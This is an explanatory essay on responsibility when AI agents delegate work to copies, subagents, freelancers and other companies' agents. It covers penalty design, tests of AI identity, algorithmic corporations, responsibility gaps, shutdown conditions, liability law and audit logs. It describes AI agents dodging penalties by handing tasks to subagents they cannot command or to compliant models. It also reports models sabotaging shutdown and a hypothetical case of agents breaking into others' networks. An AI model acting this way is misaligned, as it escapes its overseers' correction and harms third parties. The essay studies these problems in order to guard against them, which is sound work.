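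Delegation doesn't always make people more selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents* reports that people cooperated more when they delegated their contributions to artificial agents in a game where a group had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. This is possibly because choosing a delegate committed them to a plan in advance, which is useful when everyone loses if the group falls short. Deleting one team's archive to free disk space for another is closer to the earlier experiments, which offered a private gain at someone else's expense.

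### What carries over to AI delegators

The incentive to delegate carries over best to AI agents. In Bartling and Fischbacher's game, a participant who expected the recipients to punish the delegate could reduce their own expected punishment by delegating. An AI agent is in the same position if its training penalizes it for deleting archives but not for hiring someone who deletes them. If it sometimes delegates during training and gets more reward when it does, training will tend to make it delegate more often, even if it doesn't understand why this works. If it never has the chance to delegate during training, the penalty can't reinforce this habit, though the agent might still work out the plan for itself.

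Köbis and colleagues describe people cheating less when they would have to see themselves as cheats. This doesn't obviously carry over, because nothing in the attainable-utility formula corresponds to it. A language model could still show a similar pattern for a different reason. Developers train models to refuse plainly harmful requests, so a model might refuse to write the instruction "delete the other team's archive" but willingly write "free as much space as you can". The die-rolling experiments don't show whether models do this, because people wrote all the instructions. An experimenter could test this by making a model the principal.

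Refusals by human delegates acted as a brake in these experiments, and a chain of AI systems may not have one. AISI's hacking tests found wide differences between models, which suggests that some recent models do hold back from harmful actions. But an agent that can choose its subagent's model could choose one that complies. In Hamman and his colleagues' experiment, principals had to find out by trial which delegates would be stingy. An agent can start several subagents, compare them, and write the instructions for each.

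We also can't use the percentages as forecasts. The participants were playing for a few cents in front of researchers, while an agent's behaviour depends on its training and on what its operator measures. The 15% honesty rate with the dial shows that the way people give instructions can matter a lot, but it doesn't mean that 85% of operators or agents would cheat.

Armstrong's argument and the experiments both show a delegator doing better by specifying less, though neither would establish the pattern alone. In his grid world, the agent avoids the penalty by giving up control of the subagent. In the die-rolling task, people asked for more cheating when they could leave the details to the machine. A penalty that applies only to explicit orders would therefore encourage agents to leave the details to others. An agent that answers only for the commands it writes has good reason to tell a freelancer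 "find me some space" and not ask how he found it.

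## Copies and groups: one agent or many

Holding an agent responsible for its copies requires a way to tell which running systems are the same agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates how hard this can be with a story set in 2030. A homeowner taps "Yes" when Claude 6.1-Agent, an imaginary future model, offers to speed up a slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network's performance, and others consult an analysis service that runs on GPT-7. A cluster of small, cheap Qwen agents checks the router's settings and surveys nearby access points, and Alexa, which manages the home's devices, coordinates with them all.

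Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door. The home network has been using other people's access points, including a defence contractor's, after one or more AIs entered default passwords. The homeowner asks Claude to investigate. It turns out that the Qwen agents consulted MeshBoost, a network-mapping service that has its own AIs, and that an AI calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" authorized one of the proposed routings. Nobody admits to running that Claude, and the Qwen agents shut down months ago.

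### Four tests of sameness

We could treat several running systems as one agent if they have the same weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model responds), the same goal, the same memory or the same owner. By "owner" we mean the person or company they are working for. The four tests sort the story's AIs differently:

| Test | The first Claude and its seventeen copies | The Qwen agents | The GPT-7 service | The unclaimed Claude |
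|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights | One agent | Another agent | Another agent | Part of the first Claude, if its build has the same weights |
| Same goal | One agent, if all they want is a faster connection | Part of the same agent, if they want that too | Part of the same agent, if it wants that too | Unknown |
| Same memory | Eighteen agents, once their records differ | Separate agents, unless they share records | Separate agent | Separate agent |
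| Same owner | One agent | Part of the same agent, if they work for the homeowner | Separate agent | Unknown |

A developer who wants to prevent a problem from recurring cares most about the weights, because a flaw in them affects every copy. But every customer's Claude may run on the same weights, so if shared weights made copies one agent, a Claude working for MeshBoost could be the same agent as the homeowner's. Identifying agents by their weights would also mean that one agent replaced another whenever the developer updated the model in the middle of a job.

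*Where is the Mind?* (2026) summarizes the philosopher David Chalmers's reasons for rejecting the view that the model is the individual. One is that a model doesn't change during a conversation, whereas a running instance does. The hardware isn't the individual either, since one conversation can move between machines and one chip can process several conversations at once. Chalmers proposes that the individual is the *thread*, a series of running instances that carry on a conversation in turn. By that standard, the first Claude and its copies would be eighteen individuals.

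A test based on memory handles model updates better. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) points out that an agent may keep its history when its underlying model changes, and that two agents with the same persona may gather different memories. But the result depends on small engineering choices. A copy may start with only the weights or with the whole conversation so far, and an operator could make all eighteen Claudes count as one agent again by giving them a shared file of notes. Memory is more useful for judging blame than for counting agents. If one copy read that a network belonged to a defence contractor and another entered the password, we need to know whether that information reached the second copy.

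Agents can describe their goals in the same words and still have different goals. Arbel and colleagues call a goal *indexical* if it counts as achieved only when the agent itself achieves it. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro, for example, isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. The eighteen Claudes share one goal if each wants the homeowner to have a faster connection, but they have eighteen different goals if each wants to be the one that helps.

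Asking a model whether a copy is itself doesn't settle whether the two are one agent, because training can change the answer. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained versions of five open-weight models to use "I" for different things, such as the model's weights, its running instance or its goal. Each version learned from 1,200 short exchanges that defined the self but expressed no wishes. The researchers then asked whether an identical deployment running elsewhere was the model itself. Before this training, the models said yes in under 1% of responses. After it, they said yes in 70% of responses if trained to identify with their weights, 80% if trained to identify with their goal, and 0% if trained to identify with their running instance.

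The training also affected which shutdown plans the models approved. Versions that identified with their weights approved a plan to shut them down in 74% of responses if an identical deployment would take over, but in only 18% if the replacement was unrelated. The models were choosing in written scenarios and took no actions, but a penalty that shuts down one copy may not deter a model that regards the other copies as itself. The results also show that a developer could easily change what a model counts as itself, so a court shouldn't give much weight to a model's statement that a copy was somebody else.

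### Thin and thick identity

Ownership is the natural test for deciding who should pay. It leads to what Arbel and colleagues call *thin identity*, which means connecting everything an AI does to the human or company behind it. Finding out who ran the unclaimed Claude is a problem of this kind. Their term *thick identity* means sorting the AIs themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty can fall on the unit that did the harm. That involves deciding, for example, whether the other eighteen Claudes are one agent.

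Thin identity resembles the rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities. It is hard to establish because people who fear liability have a reason to hide, and starting another instance of a model is far easier than stealing a person's identity. In one hypothetical case, a user removes GPT-7's safeguards and tells it to take over home networks. GPT-7 starts fifteen Qwen agents, which trick a Claude instance into doing the damage. Anyone who read only the end of the log would blame the wrong AI and perhaps the wrong human.

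Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity isn't enough, because owners can't foresee or watch everything their agents do. They imagine a legal system in which a Wal-Mart employee commits murder and only Wal-Mart can be liable. The employee could most easily have prevented the death but would have had no legal reason to do so. They think an AI agent is in a similar position. They expect agents to respond to fines, because agents already change their plans when a tool is slow or expensive.

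The analogy is imperfect because a developer can retrain a model, but Wal-Mart can't retrain an employee's character. Holding developers liable may therefore achieve more than holding employers liable. Arbel and colleagues would rightly reply that developers can't yet give models exactly the goals they intend, but this also makes it harder to predict how an agent would respond to a fine.

They use a pair of twins to explain why thick identity is needed. Whenever Anna or Betty misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. But suppose both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can continue, and only punishing both will work. Similarly, copies need separate penalties if their goals are separate and a joint penalty if they share a goal.

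This requires knowing the copies' goals, and two copies can behave alike while pursuing different ones. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, on models that sometimes sabotaged attempts to shut them down. These models resisted more when the researchers told them that no other copy existed and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their self-interest to their copies. But the warning also made the shutdown sound more final, which might have had the same effect on a model whose goals did not involve copies.

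### The algorithmic corporation

Their solution is to make the AIs do the sorting. An *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, would be a legal person that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. It would work like this:

1. The owners register the A-corp, disclose who they are, and give an AI manager the master key, a secret code for signing the A-corp's actions.
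2. The manager gives other AIs tokens with limited powers. In the story, one copy might be able to inspect the network settings but not change them, while another might be able to spend up to $100.
3. Anyone dealing with one of these AIs checks its token against a public register. If the AI tries to do something its token doesn't cover, the transaction fails.
4. Whatever an AI does with a valid token counts as the A-corp's own act, and the A-corp can't plead that a subagent exceeded its authority.

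The tokens make each act traceable to the human owners, which provides thin identity. The owners could lose whatever they had invested. Courts could make them pay more if, for instance, they had ordered the harm or given the A-corp too little money to cover the damage it might do.

The manager's self-interest is supposed to produce thick identity. An AI needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal. If the manager gives broad powers to an AI with different goals, that AI can spend the A-corp's money on its own goals or commit a wrong that the A-corp has to pay for, and the manager has no legal remedy. Suppose one copy of Claude is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. If the first holds the master key, it might let the second compare the prices of cars to the airport but not buy plane tickets. It could give the second copy more powers as it came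 to trust it. A manager with an indexical goal wouldn't share the master key even with an exact copy.

Some managers will misjudge whom to trust, and Arbel and colleagues expect those managers' A-corps to run out of money and computing power and disappear. Each surviving A-corp should then behave like a single agent, and nobody outside needs to know how many AIs are in it or what goals they have. The proposal starts with a legal test of ownership and relies on competition to make its results match those of the test of goals.

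Competition removes A-corps that waste their resources, but it removes harmful ones only if victims discover the harm and sue. An A-corp that secretly used its neighbours' networks would save money and might do very well. It could also hire a second A-corp with hardly any assets to take the risks, a legal version of the escape Armstrong found for subagents. Arbel and colleagues think the cost of registering and funding each A-corp would discourage this, and that courts could pursue the owners of underfunded ones. But human businesses face the same obstacles and still put risky work into thinly funded subsidiaries.

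They also accept that market pressure won't be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, for example, had no chance to insist that the AI be registered. So they would eventually require AIs to act through A-corps for anything economically significant, and require businesses to check that AIs comply.

They answer three objections. One is that fines work only on beings with fears and desires. They reply that an AI only has to behave as if it were pursuing a goal. This is a fair reply, as long as the AI recognizes that the fine would hinder that goal.

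Another worry is that an AI might behave well until it is powerful enough to turn on people, and that an A-corp would help it gather resources in the meantime. One reply is that courts could see and seize those resources, and that other A-corps would have a reason to defend a legal order they profit from. But courts would have to act in time, and an AI planning to turn on people would know about the risk of seizure and could prepare for it.

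The last objection is that A-corps could come to control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues respond that someone has to receive the gains from automation, perhaps a few technology companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and share out the money. This assumes that governments could still tax A-corps that had grown rich.

### One copy's action and the policy all copies share

Even if a court treats all eighteen Claudes as one company, an investigator must still decide what to vary when asking what would have happened otherwise. Suppose seventeen copies on the shared server read the same misleading label on the archive and all send the delete command at the same moment. As with three copies, stopping one command would not change the outcome, and each command's degree of responsibility is 1/17.

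We can now add a variable P, which is 1 if the copies' shared policy is to delete folders with that label without asking the owner. Setting P to 0 stops all seventeen commands and saves the archive, so the policy is a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1.

An agent's decision to launch several copies can pass the but-for test in the same way, but not every group of copies has a common launch. Seventeen people who don't know each other might each start the same model. If all the copies made the same mistake, their shared policy would still explain why.

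Real copies don't always act alike, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose each of 17 copies has an independent 5% chance of sending the delete command. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or about 58%. Reducing the chance to 1% for one copy lowers the overall risk only to about 56%, while changing the policy so that every copy has a 1% chance lowers it to about 16%.

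A developer should test and correct the policy the copies share rather than discipline individual copies. The policy isn't necessarily the copies' fault, since none of them can change the weights it runs on. The developer can change the weights, and an operator can change the instructions all the copies receive. Some decision theorists hold that a copy should still reason as if it were choosing for all of them, because the others will reach the same conclusion.

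P also needs a narrow definition. If it stood for everything the model is disposed to do, changing it would change how the model behaves for every other customer, and nobody could say what would have happened to the archive. Copies with different instructions share less of their policy in practice. Two copies running on the same weights may respond differently to the same label if one was told to free space and the other to protect files.

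### Gaps and diffusion

A freelancer, an agent and another company's agent do not share a policy that could be corrected. When several independent parties each make part of a decision, there is a risk that nobody will be responsible for the result.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term *responsibility gap* in a 2004 paper about machines that learn. He argued that we can't fairly hold makers and operators responsible for behaviour they can't predict or control. Daniel Tigard disagreed in "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021), arguing that our ways of holding others responsible are flexible enough to cover new technology.

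Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, point out that researchers also use "responsibility gap" for a different problem: the way a group makes a decision can leave no single participant responsible, even if every participant is a competent adult. Tigard's argument doesn't remove this kind of gap, which doesn't depend on whether machines can be moral agents.

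In this research, a participant is responsible for an outcome if at some point they had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) illustrates this with a dance contest. To compete, Ann, Bob and Charles need a woman and a man dressed in the same colour. They choose their clothes independently, arrive in red, white and blue, and have to drop out. None of them could have guaranteed a match, so there is a responsibility gap, meaning that nobody is responsible for the outcome.

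Who is responsible depends on the order of the choices. If Ann chooses last and can see the others' costumes, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible for a failure. If she chooses first, Bob and Charles could each have matched her, so both are responsible. This *diffusion of responsibility* can lead each participant to blame the other or leave the problem to them.

Naumov and Tao (2025) proved in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* that many processes can't avoid diffusion. Their theorem applies when participants act one after another, each knows everything done so far, and the outcome depends only on their choices. A participant is a *dictator* if they can secure any of the possible outcomes, whatever the others do. An *elected dictatorship* is a process in which somebody is a dictator at some point, whichever course the process takes. Any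 process without diffusion must be an elected dictatorship, and if it has only two participants, one of them must be a dictator from the start. So when two participants act in turn and neither is a dictator at the start, at least one possible course of events leaves both responsible.

Having a dictator doesn't always prevent diffusion. Congress can kill any bill or pass it over a president's veto, which makes it a dictator in this model. But if the president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for its failure, since either could have made it law. A majority vote by secret ballot can avoid diffusion without a dictator, because the voters don't act in turn.

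Similarly, Naumov and Tao showed in their paper on gaps that a yes-or-no process in which everyone knows all the earlier moves has no gap if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. This theorem also covers processes in which people act at the same time. In one of their examples, a dean can either make an unpopular decision or leave it to three colleagues, who vote by secret ballot. None of the three can secure a result alone, so none is ever responsible. The dean is responsible for every outcome, including the committee's, because the dean could have decided the other way. An agent is in the dean's position if it could have left the archive alone but instead lets three copies vote on deleting it.

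The theorem fails if there is a third possible outcome. With hidden information, being free of gaps is no longer equivalent to any one form of elected dictatorship. Most delegation involves hidden information, because a freelancer rarely knows what an agent's other delegates have done, so the theorem is more a guide to the problem than a design rule.

Gaps and diffusion aren't always bad. In the American missile launch procedure that Naumov and Tao describe, the president has to give the order and two officers have to turn keys twelve feet apart. All three are responsible for a launch, because any of them could have prevented it. But if the country is under attack and no missiles fly, nobody is responsible, because none of them could have guaranteed a launch. This is a sensible arrangement for an action that nobody can undo. If deleting an archive requires two approvals, it would be a mistake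 for designers to drop one just to make it clearer whom to blame.

### Responsibility for creating a gap

*Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) adds a second way of being responsible, called *seeing to it*. A participant sees to an outcome if they could guarantee it from the start, never lost that power, and made the move that ruled out every alternative. Shi proved that if we count both kinds of responsibility and two participants act in turn, at least one of them is responsible for any outcome they could have avoided. With three or more participants, there can be an avoidable outcome for which no one is responsible.

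Shi's example is the case of Barry Beach, a prisoner in Montana who applied for clemency. The state's clemency board had to support him before the governor could free him, but legislators were considering a bill to let the governor decide alone. We can build the same structure on the shared server. A clean-up job will purge the archive at midnight. The agent has two delegates, a worker that can cancel the job and a checker that reviews decisions. The agent first chooses one of two arrangements:

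- The worker decides alone whether to cancel the job.
- The checker decides whether to allow a cancellation, and the worker can cancel the job only if the checker allows it.

Suppose the agent chooses the second arrangement, the checker refuses, and the archive is lost. Neither the agent nor the checker could have guaranteed the archive's survival, because the worker might have let the job run under either arrangement. The worker couldn't have guaranteed it either, because the checker's refusal was enough to block a cancellation. That refusal did rule out the last chance of saving the archive, but the checker couldn't have ensured the loss from the start, since the agent might have chosen the first arrangement. So nobody is responsible in either sense.

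If the second arrangement had been in place all along, only the checker and the worker would have had choices to make, and the checker would have been responsible for the loss. The agent's earlier choice hardly seems to make the checker less responsible, so it seems better to question the definition than to excuse the checker.

Even when nobody is responsible for an outcome, somebody may have *second-order responsibility*, meaning responsibility for the gap left by nobody being responsible. The agent is responsible for the gap here because it could have let the worker decide alone. If the archive had then been lost, the worker would have been responsible, because it could have saved the archive. The checker is also responsible for the gap, because it could have allowed the cancellation and left the final decision to the worker. Responsibility for a gap therefore doesn't fall only on whoever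 designed the chain.

Responsibility falls most clearly on the designer when the gap comes from a failure to assign work. In an example from *Higher-Order Responsibility*, nobody reviews a paper submitted to a conference. If the chair assigned a reviewer, that reviewer is responsible. If not, the chair is responsible for the gap. If the chair is ill and nobody has appointed a replacement, there is a second-order gap, because nobody is responsible for the first one.

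The same paper proves that if *n* participants each act once, in a known order, and the group breaks its rule, somebody is responsible at level *n* or below. Suppose three delegates with delete rights act in turn, and the first deletes the archive. The first delegate couldn't have guaranteed that the archive would survive, because the others might have deleted it. It also couldn't have guaranteed that somebody would be responsible for a loss, because the second might have deleted the archive while the third still had the chance to. But if the first hadn't deleted it, any loss would have left either the third responsible for the loss or the second responsible for the gap. The first delegate therefore has third-order responsibility.

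This model doesn't include the operator who gave all three delegates delete rights, so the theorem can't assign the operator any responsibility. Suppose we add a first move in which the operator gives the rights to either one delegate or all three. The operator then has second-order responsibility, because a single delegate with delete rights would have been responsible for any loss. If the operator could also have given the rights to nobody, the operator is directly responsible for the loss, because that choice would have guaranteed the archive's survival. The responsibility of a chain's designer thus depends on whether the model includes the designer's choice and which alternatives it allows.

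A gap in this sense also doesn't mean that nobody caused the harm or was at fault. If the other two delegates would have left the archive alone, the first delegate's command passes the but-for test, and the fact that they could have deleted it is a poor excuse.

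## Rules that extend responsibility to delegates

If an agent is responsible only for its own commands, it can escape blame by getting something or somebody else to issue them. Safety researchers, courts and engineers have all devised rules that make whoever hands over a task responsible for the delegate. Depending on the rule, a delegate is covered because the agent created it, a company employs it, or somebody gave it a password. The rules also differ in whom they hold responsible. Safety researchers write conditions for the AI agent itself, while courts look for a person or company that can pay.

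### Shutdown conditions that cover subagents

Safety researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it accepts correction from the people in charge of it, including being switched off. In "Corrigibility" (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues gave four conditions:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
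3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports that they have broken.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself.

One proposed rule is that a corrigible agent may create other agents only if those agents are corrigible too. The rule has no limit on depth, so a corrigible copy of the agent may also create only corrigible agents, and the same applies to whatever those agents create.

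Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, put much of this into mathematics. Their model of shutdown has five main variables:

- D₁ is what the agent does before anyone could ask it to stop, such as starting copies.
- H is 0 if the human asks for shutdown.
- D₂ is how the agent responds.
- S is 0 if the agent and any subagents have shut down.
- U is how well things turn out for the human, where 0 is neutral.

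They call an agent *obedient* if

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

The "do" means we set the request by hand, as in a but-for calculation, so the agent must be stoppable even if it has arranged things so that nobody would ask it to stop.

Suppose an agent on the shared server starts a copy on Monday and gives it no way to receive messages. On Tuesday the operator tells the agent to stop, and it stops at once. Its response, D₂, is fine, but the copy is still running, so S isn't 0 and the agent was not obedient. Its mistake was starting a copy on Monday that it couldn't tell to stop. Losing command of a subagent is the violation under this rule, whereas under the attainable-utility penalty an agent could do better by building a subagent that it couldn't command.

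Carey and Everitt add two more conditions. The agent must ensure that the human is *vigilant*, meaning that the human asks for shutdown whenever, as far as they can tell, carrying on would be worse than stopping. The agent must also be *cautious*, meaning that stopping it would leave the human with an expected U of at least 0. Caution rules out an agent that avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable.

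An agent that meets all three conditions gives the human an expected U of at least 0. Whenever carrying on looks worse than stopping, the human asks the agent to stop, and it does. Otherwise, carrying on is expected to be at least as good as stopping. So the human does at least as well on average as if the agent always stopped, and caution guarantees that always stopping gives an expected U of at least 0.

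The proof would still work if S left out subagents, because caution would then limit the expected harm from whatever kept running. But copies might keep deleting files after an operator pressed the button in an emergency, and most people wouldn't call that a shutdown.

Obedience is a strict condition because it requires a probability of exactly 1. If an agent starts 17 copies and each independently has a 99% chance of stopping when told, the chance that they all stop is 0.99¹⁷, or about 84%. The agent fails the condition even though each copy is fairly reliable. It could pass by starting no copies, or by starting only copies that the operator can cut off from outside.

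The condition covers the script and the copy. It doesn't fit the freelancer, because the agent didn't create him and shouldn't be able to switch him off. The nearest equivalent would be to withdraw his brief and his access. The other company's agent is hard to classify, because Carey and Everitt's definition of the shutdown problem doesn't specify what makes something a subagent. Even for the copy, the condition establishes only whether someone could have stopped it, and a copy that always obeys shutdown requests can still delete the archive before anyone sends one.

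Giving an agent a reason to meet the condition is also hard. Under *utility indifference*, designers give the agent a compensating reward whenever someone tells it to shut down, so it gains nothing by preventing the instruction. But it still has no reason to avoid creating subagents that resist shutdown. Under *causal indifference*, the agent judges its plans as if someone had set the instruction from outside. It therefore prepares for being told to stop, and has a reason to avoid creating an unstoppable copy, which would spoil those preparations. However, it has no reason to give the human the information needed for a sensible instruction. According to Carey and Everitt, no existing method met all four of the 2015 conditions in general.

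Narrower versions of the shutdown problem leave subagents out. In a 2024 formulation by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, the agent must shut down when someone presses a button, must not try to cause or prevent the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) starts from this version and explicitly sets aside the requirement to preserve people's control as the system changes. This makes sense for Thorstad's purpose of examining whether arguments about shutdown support fears of an existential catastrophe. But an agent that stops while its copies keep running meets Thornley's conditions as written, unless the copies count as part of the agent. Someone who solves the narrower problem must therefore either define the agent to include every copy or solve the problem of delegation as well.

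### Agents, employees and contractors in law

Courts have dealt with human delegates for centuries. A court would become involved in the archive case only if someone outside the company lost something, so suppose the archive belonged to a client whose files the company stores.

The law of agency covers people who agree to act on someone else's behalf and under that person's control. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that a legal agent's authority includes whatever the agent reasonably understands to be needed for the task, even if nobody spelled it out. An agent who goes beyond that authority is liable for the excess. For example, an agent who is told to spend at most $100 on a delivery but spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50. By this standard, an instruction to free disk space plausibly covers writing a script, but hardly covers giving a stranger the power to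 delete a client's files.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that at common law an agent needs the principal's express or implied permission to delegate anything except purely mechanical acts, because the principal chose the agent for their judgement. An agent who appoints a subagent is normally responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. If the subagent appoints someone else, the subagent is normally responsible to the agent for what that person does, and the agent remains responsible to the principal.

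Not everyone an agent hires is a subagent. An insurance broker who passes work to another broker answers for that broker, but a shop manager who hires a cashier doesn't answer for the cashier in the same way, because the cashier works for the shop. If we applied this distinction to the server, the agent might answer for a copy it started to do its own work, but not for a freelancer it hired in the company's name. It would still answer for hiring the freelancer if it chose him carelessly.

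But we can apply it only by analogy. A legal agent consents to the role and can face penalties, and Riedl and Desai stress that neither is true of software. Blycha and colleagues agree that the rule on delegation doesn't govern an AI agent that creates another. They suggest that the reason behind the rule may apply even more strongly, because an AI agent can create subagents faster than any principal could review them.

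*Vicarious liability* makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The employer is liable, not the supervisor who assigned the job. The rule doesn't cover everything an employee does. In 2014, an internal auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. The UK Supreme Court held in 2020 that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a vendetta against the company, not doing its business.

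A business generally isn't liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor. On the day of the Morrisons judgment, the same court decided that Barclays Bank was not vicariously liable for alleged sexual assaults by a doctor who had examined its job applicants, because he was in business on his own account. The usual justification is that contractors control how they work and can carry their own insurance. But like other fixed boundaries, this one tends to encourage companies to arrange their work so that they avoid liability. A company that would have to pay if its own technician deleted the archive by mistake may not have to if it hires a freelancer for the same job.

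The law limits this escape in two ways. A business is liable for its own carelessness in choosing or instructing a contractor, which would cover handing out delete rights without checking references. Some duties are also *non-delegable*, meaning that a business can hire a contractor to do the work but remains liable if the contractor is careless. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), the Supreme Court of California held a driver liable for a crash caused by a mechanic's bad brake repair, even though the driver had no reason to suspect a fault. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court applied the same principle to a school pupil who suffered a brain injury during a swimming lesson run by a contractor. The court gave weight to the pupil being a child in the school's care, with no say in whom it hired.

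Similarly, if the company has promised to keep the client's files safe, it is still bound by that promise when it has someone else handle them.

Of these rules, only non-delegable duties let a court avoid deciding whether the copy was part of the agent or whether the freelancer was really an employee. They depend on what the company owed the client before anyone delegated anything. But they protect only people who were already owed such a duty, so someone else whose files happened to be on the same disk would have a harder case.

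### California and the European Union

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had said, and lost. The California Legislature has now ruled out a similar argument in *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), known as AB 316, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on October 13, 2025. The bill added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

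AB 316 would stop the company from arguing in its defense that its agent decided by itself to hire a freelancer, but the law creates no new liability. A client suing over the archive would still have to show that the company was careless or had broken some other duty. The company could still present evidence that it didn't cause the harm, that it couldn't have foreseen it, or that the freelancer or another person or entity was at fault.

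Blycha and colleagues give a reason to doubt that companies could rely for long on the defence that the harm was unforeseeable. Courts in several countries ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about, so published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions put later companies on notice. A client could cite, for example, Zhong and colleagues' collection of 290 reports of coding agents misusing files.

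AB 316 also leaves unclear how fault is assigned in a chain of agents. The statute refers to the fault of another "person or entity", which presumably doesn't include an AI system. If the other company's agent deleted the archive, the defendant could cite the company's fault but probably not the agent's. Developers may also have to defend their own precautions. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Blycha and colleagues cite the case as a test of how much protection the law requires.

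The European Union has no AI-specific liability law. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault in developing or using an AI had caused harm. The Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. A year later, the Parliament's members argued about bringing it back. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members wanted AI firms to be liable in the same way as makers of other products, while a leading centre-right member said that the EU's AI Act was already a full set of rules.

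AI firms will soon be liable in that way to some extent. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products regardless of fault, and counts software as a product. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026. Member states have until December 9 of that year to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

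This directive wouldn't help the client in our example, because only human beings can claim under it and it covers only data that nobody uses for professional purposes. If the company had lost a family's photographs instead, the family could claim against the agent's developer. The family would have to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between the two, but courts must presume the defect if the developer fails to hand over relevant evidence. Courts may also have to presume the defect or the link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the family shows that it is likely.

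The directive covers delegates through the idea of a *component*, which includes software and digital services connected to the product. A manufacturer that authorized or consented to the connection is liable for a defective component. A developer that builds in a feature for starting copies has plausibly authorized the copies. It is less clear that the developer has authorized a connection to another company's agent that its own agent found online.

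People further down the chain don't reduce what the manufacturer owes. If a defect in the agent and a freelancer's carelessness together destroyed the photographs, the developer would owe the family the full amount. If two manufacturers are liable for the same damage, the family can recover all of it from either one, which can then seek a contribution from the other. But a developer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This exception could matter a good deal for AI models, whose behaviour often surprises their developers.

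The table shows how these rules apply to the four routes if the deletion was careless and the company had promised to keep the files safe.

| Rule | Script | Freelancer | Copy | Other company's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | Company pays if its human operator was careless | Company pays if the operator was careless or if the freelancer works much as an employee does | Company pays if the operator was careless | Company pays if the operator was careless |
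| Promise or non-delegable duty | Company pays | Company pays | Company pays | Company pays |
| AB 316 | Company can't blame its AI's autonomy | Same, but it can point to the freelancer's fault | Company can't blame its AI's autonomy | Same, but it can point to the other company's fault |
| EU directive (personal files only) | Developer pays if the agent was defective | Same, with no reduction for the freelancer's part | Developer pays if the agent was defective | Same, and the other agent's developer may also be liable |

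None of these rules makes the AI agent itself answerable. They affect the agent's behaviour only if the company or the developer responds by training, instructing or restricting it differently.

### Records and permissions

A rule that passes responsibility up a chain works only if someone can reconstruct the chain. *Auditable Agents* proposes two measures of how well this can be done. *Attribution completeness* is the fraction of actions for which an auditor can recover the whole chain, for example from the user through the agent and a tool to an outside service. *Attribution chain depth* is the average length of the recovered chains. If a server logs ten deletions and an auditor can trace seven of them back to the operator, attribution completeness is 0.7. A high average depth is less informative, because it may only mean that the agents delegate a lot.

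The record also has to be trustworthy. *Auditable Agents* distinguishes four levels of protection:

- At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace.
- At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries.
- At level 2, each entry contains a code calculated from the one before, so altering an entry breaks the links that follow.
- At level 3, entries carry digital signatures, so an outsider can verify them without trusting the system that produced them.

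Signatures let agents pass reports up a chain. A copy signs a report of what it did and sends it to the agent, which attaches it to its own report and signs both together. The operator can then check who reported what, even without any contact with the copy. But a signature proves only who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, not that the statement is true. A copy could sign a report that it deleted temporary files when the files weren't temporary.

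One missing detail can prevent an otherwise thorough log from showing whether a rule was broken. Suppose the operator has ruled that no contractor may have write access without approval, and the log records every grant of access but has no field for approvals. *Auditable Agents* proves that no one can then tell from the log whether the rule was broken, however many events it contains. Keeping better records seems to add little delay. In one of the paper's tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

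Permissions can prevent some of the harm that records only help to explain. The basic rule is that a delegate may never receive more access than its delegator has, and should receive only what its task needs. Access then can't grow as a task passes down the chain. An agent that can read every folder but can delete only its own team's files can't create a copy that deletes the archive. It also can't give a copy administrator rights that it doesn't have itself, which would rule out one way of moving power outside the agent boundary.

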